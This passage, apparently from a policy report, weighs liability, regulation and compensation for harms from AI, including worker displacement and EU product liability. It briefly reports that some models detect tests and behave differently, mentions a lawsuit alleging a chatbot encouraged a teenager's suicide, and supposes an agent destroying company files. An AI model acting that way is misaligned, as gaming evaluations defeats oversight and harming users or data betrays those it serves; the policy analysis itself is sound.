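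The developer knows far more than any public body about its own training methods and test results. In Shavell's model this favours liability, because each company can fit its precautions to its own risks, while a regulator that cannot see the differences must set one standard for all. But Ramakrishnan points out that lawsuits also discourage developers from looking for risks, because an investigation creates documents that show the developer knew of the risk. Victims can use these to claim punitive damages, which exceed the loss in order to punish. This is a serious drawback when society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. A regulator can order developers to test for risks, and it may know things that no single developer does, such as how rival models performed. Shavell found that a standard helps when companies underestimate a risk that the authority can see.

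A developer could escape a lawsuit in several ways. The criminal who used its model may never be found. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the developer may have no record of the misuse. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts struggle to establish causes even in controlled medical settings, and that this will be harder still for AI systems acting on their own in many fields unless developers document their work thoroughly. Victims also need expert witnesses, but Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models.

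Running costs favour liability more than any other factor does, because courts cost nothing until someone sues, while a regulator costs money every year. But the difference is small when there are only a few frontier developers to supervise. If each of the 71 people in the EU AI Office's two enforcement units cost €150,000 a year, the total would be about €11 million. Moving one developer from the $10 million programme to the $200 million one would save society about $1.6 billion in expected costs. The comparison changes for the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, because no regulator could inspect them all.

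Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally best. A safety standard sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it, so the standard can be lower than it would have to be without liability. If a company has very few assets, or victims are very unlikely to sue, liability adds nothing and regulation should be used alone.

Lawyers disagree about whether liability or regulation should come first for frontier AI. In Lawfare, an online legal magazine, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued that tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs, should play a supporting role to administrative regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals more directly with the central problem. On Shavell's factors, Weil has the better case for moderate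 harms with a clear victim and a solvent developer, while his opponents have the better case for disasters.

### A destroyed power station and a lost job

If attackers used an AI model to destroy a power station worth €1 billion and the government paid the owner, taxpayers would bear the loss instead. The country would still be €1 billion poorer, which only prevention can avoid.

Now suppose the insurer in Lyon paid its clerk €30,000 a year and pays €5,000 a year for the AI model that replaced her. The claims still get processed, and the insurer's owners and customers gain €25,000 a year through higher profits or lower premiums. If the clerk finds another job at €24,000, she loses €6,000 a year, but the country is €19,000 a year better off because it has her new work as well as the processed claims. Her loss is a transfer, since other people gained at least as much as she lost.

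Banning the model would save the clerk €6,000 a year but cost the insurer's owners and customers €25,000. Taxing €6,000 of their gains and paying it to her would make up her loss and still leave them with €19,000. A lost job therefore usually calls for a payment, while a threat to a power station usually calls for a rule.

Part of the clerk's loss may still be a loss to the country as a whole. While she is out of work, the country pays €5,000 a year for the model and she produces nothing, so it is €5,000 a year worse off than when she did the job. She may also lose skills or become ill. The longer she is out of work, the less her case resembles a pure transfer, and the more important it is to help her find a job as well as compensate her.

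Losing €6,000 hurts her just as much whether or not someone else gains, and it probably matters more to her than a few extra euros do to each shareholder. But because the shareholders have gained, the money to compensate her exists. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review by Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, reports an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI is likely to replace workers, so the central issue is who receives the gains.

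The same review cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that output can rise while welfare falls, because some profitable uses of AI are harmful. Higher output therefore does not prove that the winners gained more than the losers lost. Some transfers are also crimes, such as a ransom that a hospital pays to hackers. The hackers gain what the hospital loses, but no legislator would count their gain as a reason to let such payments continue.

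### Seven harms sorted

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, provide a useful inventory of harms, which more than 100 experts helped to write. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it has three groups:

- malicious use, including crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical attacks;
- malfunctions, including unreliable systems and loss of control;
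- systemic risks, including effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

These groups follow the causes of harm, and the report does not recommend specific policies, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *International AI safety report 2026*. A legislator therefore has to regroup the harms by the response they need. Malicious use, for example, includes both fraud, where a bank can often repay the victim, and biological attacks, where no payment can undo the harm. The table below adds an AI investment bust, which IISD's summary does not mention.

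| Harm | Can a rule prevent it? | Can money repair it? | Who could pay? | Loss or transfer? | Economy-wide? | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty biological attack | Partly | No | Government; a developer could go bankrupt | Loss | Yes, if the disease spreads | AI regulator first, then health services, treasury and central bank |
| Cyberattack using AI | Partly | Often | Attackers, if police find them; sometimes a developer or insurer | Mostly loss | If power or payments fail | AI regulator and security agencies, then a compensation body |
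| Suicide linked to a chatbot | Partly | No, though it can support the family | Developer | Loss | No | AI regulator and courts |
| Biased denial of a loan | Largely | Mostly | Lender | Partly transfer, if another applicant gets the loan | No | Financial regulator and courts |
| Loss of an occupation | Only by giving up the gains | Lost pay, yes | People who gain, through taxes | Mostly transfer | If it is fast and widespread | Employment services and benefits system |
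| Falling labour share | Not with safety rules | Yes | People who gain, through taxes | Transfer | Possibly | Legislature and treasury |
| AI investment bust | Partly, with limits on lending | Lost jobs and credit, yes | Government and central bank | Both | Yes | Financial supervisors, then central bank and treasury |

Rules can reduce the risk of a biological attack, but a regulator should not rely on model tests alone. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The regulator should also limit who can use the most dangerous abilities, and other agencies can add protection outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. For cyberattacks, AAP reports that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill. Rules for frontier developers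 do not bind the sellers of these tools, so some attacks will succeed and hospitals will need money to recover.

Lawsuits work better for the chatbot cases, because the victim is known, the conversation is often on record and the developer is usually able to pay. Ramakrishnan describes the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Raine's estate alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed the model out over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. But courts often base damages for a death on lost earnings, which can produce a low figure for a teenager. Juries in the United States can add punitive damages, but a developer should not have to guess how a jury will react to know how to treat a user in distress, and a rule can set that out in advance.

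The law already holds lenders responsible for unlawful discrimination, whether a person or a model made the decision. The financial regulator can inspect the lender's files, and the AI regulator can help by testing the model. The AI Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but its duties for those systems do not start until December 2027.

The loss of an occupation and a falling labour share can each happen without the other. Insurance clerks could all lose their jobs but find new ones at similar pay, leaving the labour share unchanged. Profits could also grow much faster than wages without anyone losing a job. Le Quesne and colleagues report that Acemoglu expects the gap between income from work and income from capital to widen even without large job losses. In that case, no particular worker could show a loss to compensate, so the response has to come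 through general taxes and benefits.

In an investment bust, companies build data centres for customers who never arrive, share prices fall and lenders lose money. Some of these losses are transfers, because investors who sold early gained from those who bought late. The unused buildings and lost jobs are real losses. Shareholders accepted the risk, so unless someone misled them, public money should go to protecting jobs and the supply of credit. Investors who expect a rescue also have less reason to be careful. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the reasons companies take too little care.

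### Hard cases

Some harms need all three kinds of response. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a country's payment system for a week, the central bank would have to lend to banks within hours. The AI regulator would need to restrict the model within days to prevent further attacks. Shops that lost sales and patients who missed treatment might wait months for compensation. A single body handling all three responses would lack the powers needed for at least two of them.

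For other harms, only prevention makes sense. If a disease killed 100,000 people, a €10 billion fund would pay €100,000 for each death, which would help families but would not repair the harm. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no working government to pay anyone. Trout notes that commercial insurers cannot cover the risk of human extinction, but suggests that governments could still charge developers a premium for it. The premium would act as a tax on the risk and could fund safety work. Safety rules would still be needed, because a developer that expected large enough profits would pay the premium and take the risk.

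It can also be impossible to show who or what caused a harm. Suppose a bank's AI model refuses 25 of every 100 applicants from one group and only 15 of every 100 equally creditworthy applicants from another. The bias has denied ten people a loan, but nobody can tell which ten. Each of the 25 refused applicants has a 40 per cent chance of being one of them. Civil courts usually require a cause to be more likely than not, so all 25 would lose if each had to meet that test alone. A regulator with figures for the whole group could order the bank to pay each of the 25 applicants 40 per cent of the loss, which would add up to the full loss of ten people.

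Layoffs are harder to attribute to AI because employers often cut jobs for several reasons at once. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, cites a *Wired* investigation that counted more than 10,000 layoffs in the video game industry in 2023, due in part to AI, but doubts that even the best journalists could tell how much AI contributed to each one. A scheme that paid only workers who could prove that AI took their job would therefore exclude many of the people it was meant to help. Ordinary unemployment insurance avoids this problem because eligibility does not depend on whether a machine or a recession caused the job loss.

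When nobody can trace a harm to its source but officials can estimate its risk, a tax can replace some of the missing lawsuits. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends relying on liability as far as possible and using a tax only to make up for the suits that victims would not bring. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of untraceable damage would carry a tax of $10 million, which even a fairly small developer could pay. However, that probability is hard to estimate. Regulators can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, but they have no comparable record for a new frontier model.

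### Common sorting errors

A bill that imposes many duties to report or consult but provides no money for payments is a sign that the legislature has wrongly handed job losses to the AI regulator. Frazier makes the related point that "kill-switches" for AI models are of little use when AI threatens the livelihood of a whole profession. The opposite error is to treat a transfer as if nobody had lost anything. A sign of this is a government forecast that gives the expected rise in output but not how much of it will go to workers.

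A compensation fund for mass deaths can make a dangerous release look acceptable. A bill that relaxes safety duties in return for contributions to the fund is the warning sign. If a law relies on lawsuits that victims cannot realistically bring, a regulator or ombudsman will receive many complaints while the courts hear few cases. If a compensation scheme demands proof that nobody can supply, it will reject most claims and may spend more on checking them than on paying people.

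A harm can also be overlooked before anyone sorts it. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a profile of 12 risks from generative AI. Frazier was surprised that job loss was not among them. A legislator who started from that list would have had no reason to ask which body should help displaced workers, or whether any agency was counting them.

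## Deciding whether AI rules should also redistribute

A legislator may accept that a lost job calls for a payment but still want the AI regulator to handle the problem, because rules cost the treasury little. The regulator could delay products that replace workers, or require employers to keep some of their staff. Such rules would redistribute income as a tax does, because workers would keep their wages while firms earned lower profits and customers paid higher prices.

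### Majone on who should choose the losers

Majone's objection concerns who has the right to make that choice. An agency that only corrects market failures aims at a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Voters have little reason to object to such a change, so they can leave the details to experts and judge them by the results. But redistribution always makes somebody worse off, and no expertise can establish how much more customers should pay in premiums to save a clerk's job. In a reply to the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, Majone argues that more debate does not help with such choices either, citing the EU's endless discussions of farm subsidies. A majority has to make these choices, through representatives whom voters can remove.

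In his 1998 article, Majone adds that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. The agency has to earn its own legitimacy by pursuing a few specific goals, so that people can tell whether it has met them. He recognises that a decision may have large effects outside those goals, as when an environmental rule eliminates many jobs. He thinks only elected politicians should settle such conflicts, and that if they overrule the agency, they should do it openly. An AI regulator that followed this approach would decide whether a model is safe enough to sell, without considering whose jobs it might replace.

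According to *Abandon Accountability*, an essay on European democracy, Majone sees the EU's farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions as side-payments that persuaded every member state to accept rules that make the whole market more efficient. A national legislature could do the same for AI by passing a law that lets employers automate quickly, together with a budget for the workers who lose their jobs. The regulator would then not have to choose between employers and workers.

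### One instrument for each goal

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen gave a more technical reason for separation in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). He called a government's goals "targets" and the things it can set directly "instruments". To reach several independent targets at once, a government generally needs at least as many independent instruments.

Suppose a regulator can only control how long a developer must wait before selling a product. Security tests take three months, but the workers whom the product would replace need 24 months to retrain. A three-month wait leaves the workers without help, and a 24-month wait keeps a tested product off the market for 21 months. A 12-month wait still delays the tested product by nine months and ends a year before the workers finish retraining. If the government can also pay the workers, the wait can last three months and the payments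 can continue for the full 24.

Tinbergen's principle covers how many instruments are needed but not who should hold them. The economist Robert Mundell argued in 1962 that when separate bodies hold the instruments, each should pursue the target on which its instrument has the most influence relative to the other instruments. Safety rules affect the danger from a model far more than they affect incomes, while payments mainly affect incomes, so Mundell's advice would also give safety to the regulator and incomes to the benefits system.

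Tinbergen's principle counts instruments without considering what it costs to use them. Raising money for payments is expensive, which can change the answer.

### When a delay is cheaper than a payment

Suppose the regulator could delay an AI product that processes insurance claims. The delay would cost firms and customers $100 million and preserve $60 million of wages. The government could instead allow the product and pay the workers $60 million. Raising that money would cost another $18 million, or 30 cents for each dollar, because taxes discourage some people from working and investing.

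| | Cost to everyone else | What the workers keep or receive |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the product | $100 million | $60 million |
| Allow it and pay the workers | $78 million | $60 million |
| Allow it and pay nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The delay and the payment leave the workers equally well off, but the payment costs everyone else $22 million less. If the delay cost only $70 million, it would be $8 million cheaper than the payment. The two would cost the same if the delay cost $78 million, which is $1.30 for every dollar of wages.

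Governments often allow a new product without compensating the workers it harms. Compared with that, the delay costs other people $100 million and gives the workers $60 million. It is an improvement only if a dollar for the workers counts for more than about $1.67 (100/60) for everyone else. If the delay cost $70 million, the threshold would be about $1.17.

Let *C* be the cost of the delay, *W* the wages it preserves, *f* the cost of raising each dollar of tax, and *v* the value of a dollar to the workers compared with a dollar to others. The delay is better than a payment if *C* is less than *(1 + f)W*, and better than doing nothing if *vW* is greater than *C*. Economists can estimate *C*, *W* and *f*, but *v* is a moral judgement. It depends partly on who the others are, since some of the insurer's customers may be poorer than the clerk. Majone's argument implies that elected politicians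 should choose *v*.

### Kaplow and Shavell: rules discourage work too

*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that redistributing through a legal rule avoids little of the 30 cents, even though a rule raises no tax. Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent of their income in tax, and legislators want to move another 1 per cent of that income to the poor. If they use a legal rule, a high earner loses 31 cents of each extra dollar, 30 in tax and one through the rule. If they raise the tax to 31 per cent, she also loses 31 cents. She has the same reason to work less either way, but a rule that departs from the most efficient one also wastes resources.

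Kaplow and Shavell illustrate this with a law on accidents. If people must pay for exactly the harm they cause, accidents cost each person an average of $1,000 a year, including precautions, injuries and damages. If courts charge rich people more than the harm they cause and poor people less, this cost falls by $500 for someone with no income and rises by $1,000 for someone who earns $100,000. Rich people then spend too much on precautions and poor people too little, so the average cost rises to $1,250 if incomes are spread evenly between those two levels. The government could instead keep damages equal to the harm, raise the income tax rate from 20 to 21.5 per cent, and increase the grant to someone with no income from $2,000 to $2,500.

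| Yearly income | Damages that depend on income, with a 20% tax | Damages equal to harm, with a 21.5% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 grant, $500 accident costs: $1,500 ahead | $2,500 grant, $1,000 accident costs: $1,500 ahead |
| $100,000 | $18,000 tax, $2,000 accident costs: pays $20,000 | $19,000 tax, $1,000 accident costs: pays $20,000 |
| Average tax revenue per person | $8,000 | $8,250 |

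Everyone has as much money as before and the same incentive to work, but the government collects $250 more per person. It can return that money and make everyone better off.

The delay that costs $70 million also discourages work if the losses of firms and customers rise with their incomes, as a tax does. It then discourages work about as much as a tax that moves the same $60 million, which brings its full cost to about $88 million and again makes the payment cheaper. On these assumptions, the delay is better only if it costs other people less than the $60 million it preserves, which would mean that the product was making the country as a whole poorer. If an estimate shows that a rule is cheaper than a payment, legislators should therefore check whether it includes the effect on work. The effect is smaller if the delay raises a flat premium, but then the poorest customers pay as much as the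 richest.

Kaplow and Shavell also give practical reasons to prefer taxes. A tax can move money from all rich people to all poor people, while a law on accidents affects only those who end up in a dispute. Legal rules also treat a whole group alike, so some of the money goes from poorer people to richer ones. Where the parties have a contract, prices can adjust and cancel the redistribution. If a law required employers to make large payments to workers replaced by AI, employers might offer lower wages when they hire. Kaplow and Shavell usually rank the income tax first, a tax on a particular product second, and an inefficient rule last. By that ranking, a legislature determined to use automation to redistribute should tax the claims product rather than delay it, so that the firms that gain most from it can still buy it.

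Their argument is about the overall distribution of income, and they set aside payments that people deserve for some other reason. This limit matters for AI. Someone can accept all of their economics and still think that society owes the Lyon clerk compensation because others gained from her loss. The income tax cannot deliver that compensation by itself, since it treats her like anyone else with the same income.

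### The objection that every rule has losers

Majone's division of labour requires distinguishing rules that correct market failures from rules that redistribute. Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, agree with him that governments may shield decisions from majority voting if nobody loses by them, but they find few such decisions. They place policies on a continuum from mostly efficient to mostly redistributive. The table lists their examples, to which we have added AI measures that might belong beside them.

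| Effect | Examples from Follesdal and Hix | Similar AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly efficiency | Court rulings on property, product standards, food safety | A common format for incident reports |
| Mainly efficiency, some redistribution | Interest rates, competition policy | Limits on exclusive deals between AI developers and cloud companies |
| Substantial amounts of both | Trade liberalisation, factory emission limits, rights for part-time workers | Expensive safety tests, which large developers can afford more easily than small ones |
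| Mostly redistribution | Farm subsidies and regional aid | Payments to displaced workers, or a ban on automating an occupation |

*Abandon Accountability* reports that Majone wants fair procedures to protect "the inevitable losers from regulatory decisions". Follesdal and Hix reply that fair procedures are not enough, and that where a policy has clear winners and losers, the people who make it should answer to voters. They also doubt that independence makes a regulator impartial, because the producers it regulates lobby it heavily.

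Their criticism weakens the distinction Majone relies on, but it doesn't support giving an independent regulator the job of redistributing. If safety rules already affect who wins and loses, a legislator has more reason to supervise the regulator closely and to hesitate before adding workers' incomes to its goals.

### Sanchirico and Liscow on what taxes miss

Kaplow and Shavell's critics use the same economic tools as they do. Sanchirico (2000) argues in *Taxes versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* that even if the government has set the best possible redistributive tax, equity justifies moving legal rules away from the efficient standard to favour people who are less well off. In the later *Deconstructing the New Efficiency Rationale*, Sanchirico accuses supporters of efficient rules of a "fallacy of distortion counting". A policy that interferes with two choices is not necessarily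 worse than one that interferes with only one, because the two effects can offset each other.

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, concede this last point. An income tax makes leisure more attractive compared with work. If yachting takes up a lot of time, a rule that makes yacht owners pay extra for accidents will discourage yachting and lead some rich people to work more. This offsets part of the harm the tax does, so the government can redistribute more for the same total harm. But a private jet saves time, so by the same reasoning the law might have to favour jet owners. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that such adjustments help the rich as often as the poor, and that taxing yachts would usually be better than changing accident law.

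Kaplow and Shavell give a second example for Sanchirico's argument that people differ in ways the income tax does not capture. In it, everyone is equally rich and owns a yacht, but some people are clumsier than others. The clumsy owners are worse off because they also stain their rugs and dent their cars. Lower damages for yacht accidents would help them, although nobody is poor. Kaplow and Shavell use this to show that Sanchirico's argument has little to do with helping the poor, but it is useful when considering displaced workers. Two people may both earn €24,000, one because she has just lost a career and the other because he has just started one. The tax office treats them the same, but a rule or payment linked to automation can distinguish between them.

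In *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, Liscow asks policymakers to use whichever method reduces inequality most efficiently, and notes that this may involve giving legal entitlements to particular people. An AI law could do this by requiring developers to get an illustrator's consent before they train a model on her pictures. If she and the developer can easily agree on a price, the training may still go ahead, and she would be paid without the law stopping anything useful. Negotiating with millions of illustrators would be far more expensive, so a legislator would need to estimate those costs before relying on this argument.

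A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, calls Kaplow and Shavell's logic "unassailable" under the assumptions of their model, but thinks readers have often taken it to prove more than it does. The proof shows that for any inefficient rule, some change in taxes would be better for everyone, but not that a legislature will make that change. For displaced workers, the choice may be between an imperfect rule and nothing, and the worked example shows that the rule can then be justified.

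### Regulators that already redistribute

Political scientists who study social policy raise a different objection, that regulators have been redistributing for years. They use the term "regulatory welfare state" for governments that pursue social goals through rules as well as spending. Levi-Faur (2014), in *The welfare state*, criticises Majone for treating the regulatory state and the positive state as alternatives, and argues that rules can be used to rescue social policy. Benish and Levi-Faur (2020), in *The Reassertion of the Regulatory Welfare State*, find that regulation and public payments for social purposes have both been growing, particularly after the financial crisis, the climate crisis and the pandemic.

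Haber (2020), in *The Political Economy of Regulating for Welfare*, studies rules that stop people in financial hardship from losing basic services. He compares electricity, water and housing credit in Britain, Sweden and Israel, and electricity and housing credit in the EU. If a regulator forbids an electricity company to disconnect a family that cannot pay, the company's owners or its other customers bear the cost. The family in effect receives a benefit that does not appear in the government's budget.

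An AI regulator could not easily copy the arrangement in which an electricity company spreads the cost of a few unpaid bills over customers who all need its network. An AI developer that had to compensate people whose jobs its model replaced would lose customers to developers that did not, unless the rule covered every model on the market. Developers also do not know whose work their customers have stopped paying for.

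Even so, this literature has two lessons for a legislator. The first is that excluding distribution from a regulator's goals may only change how people talk about it. Scott's *From Welfare State to Regulatory State* describes an Australian competition policy that allowed state governments to make rules that might restrict internal trade only if the rules corrected a market failure. Welfare groups kept their aims but quickly restated their demands as arguments about market failure. Unions and companies that fear competition are likely to describe every threat to their income as a safety risk if an AI statute mentions only safety. Their arguments would be more honest and easier to check if they could argue openly about incomes before a body with the power to act on them.

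The other lesson is that the lack of a total for regulation, which Majone described, now hides part of the welfare state. Levi-Faur argues in *Regulatory capitalism* that governments increasingly determine redistribution through regulation, so budgets are a poor measure of the welfare state's growth. An AI regulator that redistributed through its rules would add to the part of the welfare state that parliament cannot see.

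### What models of automation recommend

Several economists have worked out what a government should do about automation if it cannot compensate workers fully. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) divides workers into routine workers, whose tasks robots can take over, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. In the model, the government knows how much people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it pays low earners generously, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify, so it has to pay less than it would like.

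A tax on robots raises the pay of routine workers and lowers that of skilled workers. Because the pay gap is smaller, skilled workers gain less by reducing their hours, and the government can be more generous to people on low pay. The best tax in this model is modest and lasts only until the routine workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. If the government could identify routine workers and pay them directly, it would not need to tax robots.

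Costinot and Werning (2023), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They allow for many kinds of workers and let the government set a different income tax rate at each level of earnings, but not a different tax for each kind of worker. Using evidence on how industrial robots changed American wages, they estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1 and 3.7 per cent. For imports from China, which also created winners and losers, they estimate a best tax of between 0.03 and 0.11 per cent. They show that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality rises, so a legislator should not assume that more automation always justifies a higher rate.

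Taxes of this size would not have saved the Lyon clerk's job. They would add between €50 and €185 a year to the cost of a model priced at €5,000 a year, and her employer would still save more than €24,800 a year by replacing her. They would change the decisions only of firms that were almost indifferent between a worker and a machine.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) makes a stronger case for slowing automation, because it does not depend on any preference for equality. Workers who lose their jobs take time to find work in another occupation, and they cannot borrow much in the meantime. A clerk who cannot get a loan to spread her loss over many years has to cut her spending sharply now, so money this year is worth much more to her than money later. Firms ignore this when they weigh the cost of automating today against future savings at the market interest rate, so they automate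 too fast.

Suppose the government can tax automation but cannot give displaced workers enough to make up for the loans they cannot get. Beraja and Zorzi find that it should then slow automation while workers are moving to other occupations, and stop intervening in the long run. In their calibrated model, this raises welfare by about 4 per cent, and the gains are still important when social insurance is generous. In the worked example, the $60 million of wages would be worth more than $60 million to the workers, because it comes when they cannot borrow.

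*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) also recommends slow adoption, but for a reason unrelated to transfers. In its model, a new technology may cause great damage, and firms that have adopted it may be unable to go back to the old one. Society learns about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, a more productive technology should be adopted more slowly. Firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. Taxing every industry at the same rate helps but is generally not enough, because the industries that gain most from adopting early may not be the ones where adoption is safest. The paper does not provide a tax rate that a government could copy.

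The damage in this last model is an ordinary externality, so even on Majone's strict view an AI regulator may slow adoption because of it. The other models concern the incomes of people who lose their jobs, which Majone would leave to elected politicians. When a regulator delays a product, it should therefore state whether the reason is damage or lost income, because the two call for different evidence. For damage, it needs to show what it expects to learn by waiting, and for lost income, that workers will use the time to find other jobs.

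The estimates for robots may also be a poor guide to AI. Industrial robots mainly replaced factory workers on ordinary pay, but AI can do much of the work of programmers, lawyers and other well-paid professionals. A delay that protected highly paid programmers while raising the price of software for everyone else would redistribute in the wrong direction. Kaplow and Shavell's warning about private jets applies here, since the same theory that supports a tax on factory robots could support a subsidy for AI that competes with the best-paid workers. All of these models also assume that the government sets the right tax and removes it on time, but pressure from the protected firms may stop a real government from doing so.

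### When the AI regulator should weigh distribution

In most cases, legislators should tell the regulator to deal with each danger at the lowest cost, report who gains and loses, and leave any payments to other bodies. They have good reason to let the regulator do more in the following situations.

- **Two rules work equally well.** A regulator that wants to restrict dangerous biological abilities to genuine researchers could make every user buy a private identity check, or it could accept proof of employment at a registered laboratory. If both keep criminals out equally well, it can choose the one that costs poorer laboratories less. Kaplow and Shavell's objection does not apply, because the choice wastes nothing.
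- **A rule is cheaper than a payment.** The comparison should count the effect of both on work, the cost of running the payment scheme, and the workers whom the scheme would miss. In the worked example, if running the scheme cost another $25 million, the payment would cost $103 million and the $100 million delay would be slightly cheaper, as long as the delay did not discourage work.
- **Payments will arrive late.** If the government needs nine months to set up a benefit for displaced workers, the regulator could phase in the product over those nine months. Beraja and Zorzi's model supports a temporary delay of this kind when workers cannot borrow.
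- **The legislature has chosen a rule instead of payments.** It may do this because voters dislike the tax, for example. It should then tell the regulator how much weight to give to the workers' losses.

If legislators have rejected payments and have not told the regulator to protect wages, a regulator that did so by other means would be overruling them. Kaplow and Shavell note the same problem with judges who try to make up for a legislature's reluctance to redistribute, and doubt that judges could move much money before legislators noticed.

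A regulator also needs the legal power to act in each of these situations. The EU's AI Office could choose the gentler of two safety rules, but neither it nor the officials who enforce California's SB 53 could delay a safe product to save jobs. At the US federal level, *Trump v. Slaughter* weakens Majone's objection, because the leaders of an AI regulator would answer to an elected president. It also makes a temporary delay less predictable, since a new president could, within the statute's limits, extend or cancel it for political reasons.

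### Safeguards

The statute should settle the value judgement that the regulator is least able to make. It could name the workers whom the regulator may consider and set a ceiling on cost, for example $1.30 for each dollar of wages preserved. Without a ceiling, officials would have to choose the figure, and companies and unions would lobby them about it. The ceiling would also give courts a definite standard for checking the regulator's decisions.

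A regulator's duty to give reasons matters most when a decision makes some people poorer to benefit others. Before adopting such a rule, the regulator would therefore publish an estimate of who would pay and who would benefit, by both income and occupation, alongside the cost of a direct payment. Its annual report would add up these estimates, so that Parliament could see how much the regulator had redistributed that year and decide whether it would rather have raised the money in taxes.

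The delay would end on a fixed date, or earlier if a specified event occurred, such as the first payment from the new benefit scheme. Only the legislature could renew it. Without these limits, insurers that had been slow to automate would have a strong incentive to ask for another year and to present the request as concern for their clerks. This lobbying would be easier to expose if the regulator had to hear from customers and from companies that want to use the product.

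Ministers or parliament would decide on any rule that affected more than a set number of jobs, perhaps 10,000. This applies Majone's advice about significant conflicts of values, and with a set number the regulator would not have to judge what is significant.

Arguments about jobs can also weaken safety rules. A developer facing a recall may warn that it will have to dismiss 5,000 employees, and businesses that depend on its model may add their own warnings. A statute that tells the regulator to consider workers' incomes without any limit gives these warnings legal force. Legislators should let the regulator consider incomes when it chooses between equally safe rules or decides how quickly to phase in a safe product, but not when it decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

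## Compensating people injured by AI

Even a regulator that always puts safety ahead of jobs will miss some dangers, and some of the people harmed will be able to trace their injury to an AI system. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to harm himself, a program that reads scans may miss a tumour, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) may destroy a company's files. The losses can range from a few thousand euros to billions. The table lists five ways to pay for them, roughly in order of the total loss each can handle.

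| Arrangement | Losses it suits | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court claim | One victim or a few, up to what the company can afford | The company at fault or the maker of the product | Proof is slow and expensive |
| Compulsory insurance | Up to hundreds of millions, perhaps a few billion | Developer's insurer | Insurers may refuse or charge the wrong price |
| Industry pool | Billions from one disaster | All developers | Several may fail at once |
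| No-fault fund | Thousands of similar injuries that add up to billions | Users or developers, through a charge | Careless developers pay no more than careful ones |
| The state | More than the industry can pay | Taxpayers | Developers take risks at public expense |

### Claiming from a manufacturer in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies first put on the market from 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It also defines software as a product, which settles a long dispute among lawyers. The definition covers AI systems, including those people use over the internet, but the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

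Suppose a health chatbot tells a man in Madrid to take ten times the correct dose of his heart medicine, and he spends a month in hospital. He has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The man has his chat history but knows nothing about the company's tests, so the Directive makes proof easier in four ways:

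- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
- The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
- Once he has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if damage of this kind is typical of such a defect.
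- If the case is still too technical for him to prove after disclosure, he only needs to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. If it loses, the man can claim the full amount from it or, if a defect in the underlying model caused the harm, from the model's developer, leaving the two to divide the cost between themselves. The company cannot limit its liability to him in its terms of service, and Spain cannot cap it by law.

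A company is not liable for a defect if it proves that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, which often surprise their own developers. Member states may remove it for particular kinds of product. A company is also not liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, which probably excludes damage that an agent does while its developer is still testing it.

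The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the victim did not use for work. The man could recover his lost earnings as well as his medical costs, because both follow from his injury. The insurance clerk in Lyon has lost earnings but was not injured, so she could not claim.

Companies and public bodies cannot claim either. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, a patient who became sicker as a result might have a case, but the hospital would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. The patient would first have to persuade a court that a model is defective if criminals can misuse it. If the patient succeeded, the AI company could not reduce its payment just because a criminal contributed to the harm.

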